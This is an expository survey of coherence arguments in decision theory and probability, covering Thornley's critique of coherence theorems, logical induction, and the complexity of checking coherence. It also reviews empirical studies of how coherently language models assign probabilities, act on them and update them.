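The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks there is a more general reason to expect coherence from an advanced AI. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he argues that agents which can't be described as maximizing expected utility waste things they want. If somebody pays a penny to swap one pizza for another and keeps swapping until they have the first pizza back, they would have done better to keep the penny. In Yudkowsky's view, many theorems support the same conclusion, and no rival account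 of decision-making has comparable support. Others have gone on to argue that capable AI systems will therefore pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected the first step of this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that no theorem implies that agents that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. By John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, an agent can be represented this way exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete, which is one of the axioms in question.

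Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley's example of a gap in preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither if a dollar were added to the egg. An indifferent person would then choose the egg, so this person isn't indifferent.

Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to expose it to a money pump. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It had no preference against either trade, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

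Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If it prefers X to Y, the policy rules out Y. This would go against its preferences only if it also preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to both, so it would have kept X if it had foreseen this choice.

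Some critics thought that Thornley was attacking a definition. One commenter on the post proved a small theorem that if an agent can state how much it would pay to switch between any two worlds, and can't be money-pumped, then its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it doesn't show that the agent is an expected-utility maximizer. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. They agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

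Another objection is that the policy makes the agent's preferences look more complete from the outside. After refusing to trade the album for the egg alone, the agent behaves like someone who ranks the album higher. But its apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers.

The strongest reply is that agents with incomplete preferences miss gains, even if nobody can exploit them. John Wentworth once defended such preferences but changed his mind, and he and David Lorell argued against them in *Why Not Subagents?*. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni.

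| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose half the time they have mushroom and somebody offers anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. With the vetoes, David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to accept both trades, the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. They get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. If one offer is more common, they can accept it only some of the time, at random, to keep the amount of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit to more complete ones.

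They list several weaknesses in their own argument. It requires John and David to expect the same offers, and it assumes they consider the future when making the contract but ignore it when trading. The argument also treats an agent with gaps as a committee whose members have complete preferences and can veto trades, but a single agent may have no such members. If it can't compare anchovy with the other two toppings, it isn't clear that it must change its preferences to gain more pepperoni and less mushroom in a lottery with anchovy.

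Nate Soares, who had persuaded Wentworth, wrote *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In it, a character based on Wentworth says that competition stops systems from being pumped for resources, but gives them no similar reason to avoid preferences that depend on the path they took. The other character replies that a system good at getting what it wants would avoid such preferences because they make it pass up gains. This reply is a prediction about capable systems, and the theorems don't prove it.

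Even if advanced AI systems will be coherent, that may tell us little about what they will do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Someone who pays to swap pizzas in a circle might enjoy swapping pizzas. We can't call this a waste without knowing something about what that person wants.

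Almost all of this dispute is about preferences, and Thornley's argument doesn't undermine de Finetti's theorem. But credences can have gaps too. An agent that buys the rain ticket only at 0.50 or less and sells only at 0.70 or more has no preference between the ticket and 0.60 in cash, and it may miss gains at prices between its buying and selling limits. Whether it should settle on a single credence is much the same question as whether Thornley's agent should rank the egg and the album.

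### Do language models act on their stated credences?

Researchers have constructed Dutch books and money pumps from language models' answers. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reported that ChatGPT didn't recognize that some sentences were logically equivalent and was therefore open to Dutch books. Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found that incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences make language models directly exploitable in these two ways. A bettor could profit from this only if the model controlled money and would trade at its stated prices.

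A money pump requires intransitive preferences, which are more common in some models than in others. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3. Their choices were generally transitive, and the violations occurred only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. Andrews also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though models that did more reasoning before answering complied much better.

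A model could have coherent credences and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them when it acts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether models' decisions fit their stated probabilities in four medical tasks. Each model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, all from 2025.

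The test works even if the researchers don't know what a model values. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same probability of heart disease, 0.3, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the stated number is the agent's real credence and the evidence about the patient affects its choices only through that credence. The result holds for a broad class of agents, including ones that choose partly at random.

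All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often only slightly. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5 to 6 percent, and for two of the three the margin of error included zero. For Llama 4 Scout the reduction was 15 percent.

A second test checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the requirement, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated it. A bettor could therefore use the stated probabilities as a rough guide to what these models would do, but could not safely treat them as prices. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believed its stated probabilities, since a sophisticated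 enough model could misreport them.

Yamin and colleagues also checked the probabilities for coherence. They divided patients into groups by an attribute, then asked for the probability of belonging to each group and the probability of the condition within it. The average of the condition probabilities, weighted by the group probabilities, should equal the model's overall probability of the condition. The gap between the two was typically much larger than for a statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and the language models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

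## Can a reasoner with limited computation be coherent?

A coherent agent must have credence 1 in every theorem of logic and mathematics, because a theorem is true in every possible atom. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and no real reasoner meets it.

Nobody has computed the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 0.1. These credences look sensible and sum to 1, but arithmetic allows only one digit, so coherence requires credence 1 in that digit and 0 in the others. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) note in *Logical Induction* that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

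As in the starlight example, a bettor can sell the agent tickets that will never pay. The philosopher Ellery Eells concluded that, in general, the bettor needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't to do this, a point Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues repeat in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

Yet credences like these are useful. Coherence allows only a credence of 0 or 1 that a large number N is prime, but before doing any divisibility tests, a mathematician can estimate the chance as 1/ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

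Even with unlimited time, no algorithm can give coherent credences to all arithmetical statements while giving the usual axioms credence 1. Suppose one could. We could go through the statements one by one, accepting either the statement or its negation, whichever kept the credence in everything accepted so far above 0. At least one of the two always would, because the credences in each option combined with what we had already accepted add up to the credence in what we had already accepted. This procedure would be an algorithm that produces a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which J. B. Rosser's strengthened version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

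### The cost of checking and computing

Checking coherence can also take too much computation for claims simpler than those of arithmetic. Thirty yes-or-no claims with no logical connections between them have 2³⁰ atoms, about a billion, and the linear program for the arbitrage profit has a constraint for each one. A hundred such claims have about 10³⁰ atoms.

A better method might avoid listing the atoms, but probably no method is always fast. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether credences in general logical formulas are coherent is NP-complete. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, but a fast way to find one would also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

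If n credences are coherent, they fit a distribution that puts weight on at most n + 1 atoms. Listing those atoms and their weights proves that the credences are coherent, and this proof is quick to check. Finding the atoms and weights is hard even for a single credence. Suppose an agent has credence 1 in a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not". That credence is coherent exactly when some atom makes the formula true. Deciding whether one does is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete.

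A Bayesian network stores a distribution more compactly, as a diagram that links each claim to the few others it directly depends on, with a table of conditional credences for each claim. If each of 30 claims depends on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough. These numbers define a single distribution, so the credences are coherent by construction, but computing one of them can take a very long time. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

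In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that estimating a conditional credence is also NP-hard, for any guaranteed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5. Doing better is hard because such estimates could be used to solve long logical formulas. A network can represent a formula whose inputs are fair coin tosses, and the estimate can be of the probability that the first toss was heads, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above 0, so the formula has a solution that starts with heads. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 1, so there is a solution that starts with tails. Fixing that toss and repeating the process for the next one would find a solution to any formula that has one.

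These are worst-case results, and they don't show that coherence itself requires a lot of computation. An agent could store 1,000 possible atoms and answer every question with the share of them in which the claim is true. Its answers would be fast and coherent. But if it learned something that was false in all 1,000, it could not conditionalize, because its credence in the evidence would be 0. If the claims have complicated logical connections, finding even one possible atom can be as hard as solving a satisfiability problem. The computationally hard part is having coherent credences that also take account of everything the agent has learned.

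Ian Hacking proposed a more lenient norm in 1967, under which a logical fact constrains an agent's credences only once the agent knows it. An agent that hasn't noticed that A implies B may be more confident of A than of B, but it must correct this when it finds the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't settle which credences the agent should have before it finds a proof. For a digit of π that the agent hasn't computed, Hacking's norm allows credence 0.1 in each possible value, but it also allows 0.91 in 7 and 0.01 in each of the others.

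### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a norm that would also apply before a proof is found. They kept the Dutch book argument's bettor but limited the bettor's computing time. The definition has four parts.

Every day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a formal language, and must buy or sell tickets on the sentence at that price. The price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence.

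A deductive process publishes a growing list of proved sentences. For example, on day n it might publish every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Each addition can rule out atoms, which here are assignments of true or false to every sentence. An atom remains on day n if it makes every sentence on the list true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

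A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The strategy specifies how many tickets to buy or sell at any given prices. These amounts must change continuously with the prices, so a trader can't switch suddenly from buying to selling at a price of 0.5.

The last part is the meaning of exploitation. Let Tᵢ(φ) be the number of tickets on sentence φ that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for sales, and let Pᵢ(φ) be the price. Let w(φ) be 1 if φ is true in atom w and 0 if it is false. After day n, the trader's total gain in atom w is

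Vₙ(w) = Σᵢ Σ_φ Tᵢ(φ)(w(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)), summing over days i from 1 to n.

The trader exploits the prices if these gains, across every day and every atom remaining on that day, are bounded below but not above. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the 4.50 it had spent by day 9, when the tickets might still have been worthless. From day 10 every ticket is certain to be worth 1, so the trader's total gain is 0.50 times the number of days. The trader exploits the reasoner because this gain grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds 4.50. A trader that made a sure profit of 0.10 once and then stopped would not exploit the reasoner, because its gains have an upper limit.

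A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 0.20 and ten on B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the tickets are worth at least 10 in every remaining atom. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the trade without limit.

### Setting the prices

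Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists by describing an algorithm for one. Each day it does the following.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that runs over its limit makes no trades that day.

2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget in any remaining atom.

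3. It adds up all the trades, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The combined trader can't lose more than 2 in total. If any trader on the list exploits the prices, the combined trader does too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and loses at most 2 on the rest.

4. It looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain. Imagine raising each price by the number of tickets the combined trader would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, without going above 1 or below 0. The trades are continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the combined trader buys only tickets that cost 1, sells only tickets that cost 0, and otherwise doesn't trade.

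5. It searches for fractions close enough to those prices that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ that day in any atom. These limits add up to 1, so the combined trader never exploits the prices, and therefore no trader on the list does.

Suppose two traders can buy or sell tickets on one sentence. At price p, the first buys 10(0.7 − p) tickets and the second buys 5(0.4 − p). Together they buy 9 − 15p, which is zero at the fixed point, p = 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys one ticket and the second sells one.

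Continuity matters most for sentences about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that bought it below 0.5 and sold it otherwise would trade at every price. A continuous trader must gradually stop buying before it starts selling, so at some price in between it doesn't trade.

### What logical inductors learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derived many properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any reasoner without the property. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.

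Coherence in the limit is a weak achievement by itself. A reasoner could assign every sentence probability 0 and change a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof appears, and in the limit it would assign probability 1 to exactly the theorems. The more impressive results are about sentences that the deductive process has not reached.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs. For each input n, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, though this might take far longer than n days. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1. If the price kept falling below 0.9, a trader could keep making a profit by buying a ticket, waiting for the proof and repeating. The same result holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can generate, however long the proofs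 are.

Prices can become nearly coherent without anyone knowing the answer. For input n, the day-n prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. A trader can enforce this with an ordinary Dutch book, without predicting the output. Similar traders enforce every linear relationship between sentences that a polynomial-time program can list.

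When no permitted strategy can find a pattern, the prices approach the observed frequency. For example, if no such strategy can pick out which digits of π at positions 10ⁿ are more likely to be a 7, the price on day n of "the digit at position 10ⁿ is a 7" approaches 0.1. This supports the intuitive credence of 0.1, which strict coherence forbids.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one ticket for at most 0.50 once the price dropped below 0.50, another for at most 0.25 once it dropped below 0.25, and so on. The trader would spend no more than 1 in total on an unlimited number of tickets, all of which would be worth 1 in some remaining atom.

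### What the criterion doesn't guarantee

Logical induction doesn't guarantee coherence on any particular day. Someone could replace all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with 0, and it would still be a logical inductor, because exploitation depends on what happens over infinitely many days. On day 17 it might price B at 0.01 and "A and B" at 0.12. A bettor who bought a ticket on B from it and sold it a ticket on "A and B" would make at least 0.11.

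There is also no general way to calculate how long the reasoner will take to improve. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays within any given distance of 1. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking for a price too low for a theorem. One of these searches would always succeed, because the limiting price of a non-theorem is below 1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

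The algorithm is also impractically slow. It finds patterns by trying every polynomial-time program, and prices by trying lists of fractions and checking them in every relevant atom. A user can't direct it to work on one conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical model and don't intend it for practical use.

Even in the long run, a trader with more computing time could profit by working out the digits of π that the reasoner prices at 0.1 and buying only winning tickets. The criterion excludes such traders, so a logical inductor is safe only from traders with limited computing time.

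Yuan describes the logical induction criterion as a weak ban on Dutch books, but in one respect it is stricter than the usual ban. A reasoner that used a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day would satisfy the usual ban, because those prices are perfectly coherent, but it would not be a logical inductor.

To see why, take an endless list of yes-or-no sentences for which the axioms rule out no combination of answers. The first m sentences have 2ᵐ combinations, whose prices sum to 1, so at least one combination costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ. A trader goes through all the combinations for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each day it sells the tickets from the day before and spends up to 1 on the next combination. The prices never change, so it gets its money back each time and never risks more than 1. But when it reaches a combination that costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ, it can buy 2ᵐ tickets, and it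 would gain at least 2ᵐ − 1 if that combination were true. No proof can rule the combination out, so the trader's possible gains have no upper limit.

This trader exploits the fixed prices even though its profit isn't guaranteed, and the same argument applies to any coherent prices that never change. The strategy fails against a real logical inductor because the trader can't count on selling at the price it paid. The criterion therefore tests how prices change as well as whether they are coherent, so a coherent agent can fail it.

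### Bettors limited to a few claims

Dragonevskiy limits how many claims the bettor can combine bets on, instead of limiting its computing time. On rung k of this ladder, the limit is k claims, and the claims must be related by a listed rule of inference. On rung 2, the bettor can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two wordings of the same claim. Rung 3 adds groups such as two claims and their conjunction.

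Per unit of stake, such a bettor can guarantee at most the largest arbitrage profit on any permitted group. If that profit is zero, each group fits some distribution, but different groups may need different distributions. The profit can't fall as k rises, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit once the bettor can use all the claims together.

For a fixed group size k, the time to check every group grows only polynomially with the number of claims. Thirty claims contain 4,060 groups of three, each with at most eight atoms. Checking them all takes 4,060 small linear programs instead of one with over a billion constraints.

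The saving has a drawback, because credences can pass every check on one rung and fail on the next, as they did in the rain and wind example. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal are each on one of two teams. An agent has credence 0.9 that Ann and Bob are on different teams, 0.9 that Bob and Cal are, and 0.9 that Ann and Cal are. Any two of these claims can be true or false in any combination, so every pair of credences is coherent. But all three claims can't be true, because there are only two teams. A bettor who can use three claims sells the agent a ticket on each for a total of 2.70. Each ticket pays 1 if its claim is true, so the agent gets back at most 2 and loses at least 0.70.

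| Atom | Ann and Bob differ | Bob and Cal differ | Ann and Cal differ | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one team | False | False | False | −2.70 |
| Ann on her own | True | False | True | −0.70 |
| Bob on his own | True | True | False | −0.70 |
| Cal on his own | False | True | True | −0.70 |

The bettor is guaranteed a profit of at least 0.70, or about 0.23 per unit staked, but could not guarantee any profit by betting on only two of the claims.

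Conflicts among larger groups of claims can go undetected even at higher rungs. Suppose five people sit in a circle and the agent has credence 0.9 that each pair of neighbours is on opposite teams. At most four of the five claims can be true, so a bettor can sell the agent all five tickets for 4.50 and keep at least 0.50. But any four of the claims can be true or false in any combination, so a bettor limited to four tickets has no sure profit. The same holds for any larger odd number of people, with a bettor limited to all but one of the tickets, if the credences are close enough to 1. No fixed rung therefore guarantees full coherence. However, the sure profit in a circle of m people is at most 1/m per unit of stake, so the conflicts that only higher rungs detect are also smaller.

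An agent with limited computation can be coherent on every rung, as the agent with 1,000 stored atoms is while using little computation. Dragonevskiy therefore goes too far in concluding from the NP-completeness result that any such agent can be coherent only up to some rung. The result limits how quickly anyone can check an arbitrary set of credences. A language model that answers each question separately doesn't draw its answers from a shared list of atoms, so testing them in small groups is often the only practical check.

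## How incoherent are current language models?

Early tests of language models also used small groups of claims. *Latent Coherence* cites 2024 work by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, who found that models violated complementarity and the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such rules to forecasts of real events. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation test on 58 percent of the pairs taken from forecasting websites. An error counted as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. More consistent models generally had better Brier scores, but this depended on the rule. On one set of questions, models that did better on the negation test were slightly worse forecasters.

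### A betting test of fifteen models

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a larger test based on 100 "stock-days", each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025. They gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would be in a given range. The four basic ranges were a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session and calculated the arbitrage profit, the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake.

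The earlier example comes from this test. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other, which allows a guaranteed profit of about 0.011. The smallest correction that makes them coherent is to raise the first two by about 0.011 and lower the third by the same amount.

Andrews and Sarkar describe these answers as particularly incoherent, but some models did far worse on average. The mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a set of answers coherent would typically require changing no answer by more than about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, but at least one answer by about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

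Newer models weren't always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was more than a year old at the time, and the other models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, which may have affected the ranking. Even GPT-OSS-120B was measurably incoherent. Its arbitrage profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, while rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

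The more coherent models were also more accurate. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91, although the Brier scores covered a narrow range, from 0.197 to 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar could tell 101 of the 105 pairs of models apart by their coherence but only 32 by their accuracy. Some models' training data may have included the dates in the test. A model that had memorized the outcomes would do well on both measures, which could explain part of the correlation.

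Incoherence also grew when the questions had more logical connections. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar used question sets of the same size, all about returns on two days. Sets that included an event and all of its parts had an average arbitrage profit 0.0021 higher than sets with looser connections.

### Irrelevant remarks and repeated questions

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. In one experiment, they added a remark from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the seven remarks made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The two largest increases came when the person said they felt optimistic or that their gut feeling was around 70 percent.

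A small bias can have this effect if it applies to every question. Suppose a coherent model moves each answer one twentieth of the way towards 0.7. The probabilities of the four basic ranges then sum to 1.09 instead of 1. A bettor who sells the model a ticket on each range can guarantee a profit of 0.0225 per unit of stake, about ten times the usual figure for GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar didn't establish that such a bias was the cause.

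Relevant information sometimes reduced coherence too. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but adding a news headline about the company made it less so. Instructions to count the past returns in each range, use those proportions as starting estimates and then apply judgment also reduced coherence.

Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt was the most effective change. It reduced the arbitrage profit almost to zero, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce.

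Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers helped much less. Averaging can't increase the arbitrage profit on average, and it helps when random errors cancel out. But 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five attempts, so averaging left those answers and any conflicts among them unchanged.

### Newer models and hidden causes

Other models vary more, especially when the wording changes. *Latent Coherence* measured this in seven models from 2026, using questions with an intermediate step. In one example, a newspaper reports on whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from the paper's record whether it is careful or careless. The correct probability that the paper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closing must therefore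 be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The test checked whether each model's answers followed the law of total probability. Each model gave the overall probability and the probability of each part in separate sessions, and the test compared the direct answer with the one calculated from the parts.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 0.5. All seven models did well on simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of "careful" and "careless" summed to 1. They were also nearly coherent on most questions that amounted to a calculation with stated numbers. The largest gaps came from questions that described the evidence in words such as "usually" and asked about several linked claims.

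The test used three wordings of some questions to separate noise from lasting conflicts. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps tended to persist. But the sample was small, and the uncertainty ranges for the two models' persistent gaps overlapped.

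More reasoning didn't reliably make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used nearly 17,000 and came third. When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than about another, its answers were no more coherent.

In every model, direct answers that conflicted strongly with the answers calculated from their parts had at least twice the average error of those that agreed, so a large gap was a useful warning sign. But it didn't show which number to correct. When the two conflicted, Gemini's direct answers were usually further from the truth than the calculated ones, while Haiku's were usually closer.

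### A model built to output probabilities

Li and colleagues tested whether a model designed for the purpose does better. They compared Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model with downloadable weights. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a premise might imply a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied and, separately, whether it was true that it did not apply. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should sum to 1.

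Qwen's credences were measured in two ways, from the probability of the first token of its answer and from the number it wrote when asked for a probability. In the table, "yes" means a probability above 0.5.

| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

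Some of Jev's error could have been random variation, so Li and colleagues asked it every question twice. Its two answers differed by 0.012 on average. They calculated that a coherent system with this much variation would have an average error of about 0.013, which they called the noise floor. Jev's error was five times as large.

Qwen's probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum averaged 0.74 for its first-token probabilities and 1.05 for the probabilities it wrote out. At least part of the incoherence therefore comes from how the probabilities were elicited, and neither figure alone shows how coherent the model's underlying credences are, if it has any.

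Jev's negation error was small, but its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 instead of 1. It gave each label a probability of 0.38 on average, when the average should have been one third. This excess counts once in a negation pair but three times in the sum of the three labels.

These results may not apply to larger language models. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning turned off, and they cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

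### Does better calibration bring coherence?

Matta and colleagues write in their abstract that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of coherence unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. When they told Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to think step by step, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its conjunction error fell from 0.244 to 0.144. Conjunction error is the gap between the model's confidence on a two-step question and the product of its confidences on the two steps, two values that should be equal.

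But the same instruction had almost no effect on violations of the law of one price, which requires a claim to receive the same credence however the question is worded. The average difference between paraphrases fell only from 0.498 to 0.488. In another comparison, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original, but its conjunction error was 15 percent higher.

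These comparisons used only 200 questions per task, and the models are now old. The results suggest that calibration and coherence can change independently, so a developer who fixes one still has to check the other.

### Do models update coherently?

The tests so far compare credences given the same evidence. To study how credences change, researchers often test the martingale property, which requires an agent's expected future credence to equal its present one. Suppose the agent will learn exactly one of E₁, E₂ and so on, and will conditionalize on it. Its expected future credence in X is then

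Σᵢ Cr(Eᵢ) · Cr(X given Eᵢ) = Σᵢ Cr(X and Eᵢ) = Cr(X).

In the weather example, the agent is equally likely to move to 0.8 or 0.4, which average to its current credence of 0.6. An agent that expects to be more confident of rain tomorrow should already be more confident today.

The property is necessary for conditionalization but not sufficient. The agent that planned to stay at 0.6 whatever it learned about the wind satisfies it, although a bettor could make a Dutch book against that agent.

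In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested the property by letting models generate their own data. In their example, a model sees the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the next one, either immediately or after inventing results for several more patients. The invented results contain no new information, so the prediction should be the same on average either way. In experiments with simple artificial data, models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 violated this in some settings, with predictions drifting as the invented sequences grew longer.

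In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a milder problem with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly while its earlier answers remained in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The martingale property predicts a stable average, but a stable average doesn't prove that the property holds, because individual runs could still move in predictable ways.

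Other researchers gave models outside evidence and directly tested whether they followed Bayes' rule. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues measured how a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's odds that a speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. Bayes' rule requires multiplying the odds by the probability that an Austen fan would say this, divided by the probability that a Shakespeare fan would. The researchers took all of these numbers from the model itself and compared the actual changes with the required ones on a logarithmic scale.

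The correlation between the two was higher in larger models. Among the ten models listed in detail, it ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 about 100 times as large. But every model updated too little. In those ten, the fitted slope was between 0.30 and 0.48, whereas exact agreement would give 1. The correlation doesn't measure this shortfall, since a model that always made a tenth of the required update would have a perfect correlation. The largest model had about 15 billion parameters, and none had been trained to chat, so the results may not carry over to current assistants.

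Updating can also get worse during a long interaction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a similar measure on Llama 3.1 70B in repeated games. The slope was near 1 in early rounds but later fell below 1, which means the model reacted too weakly to new evidence.

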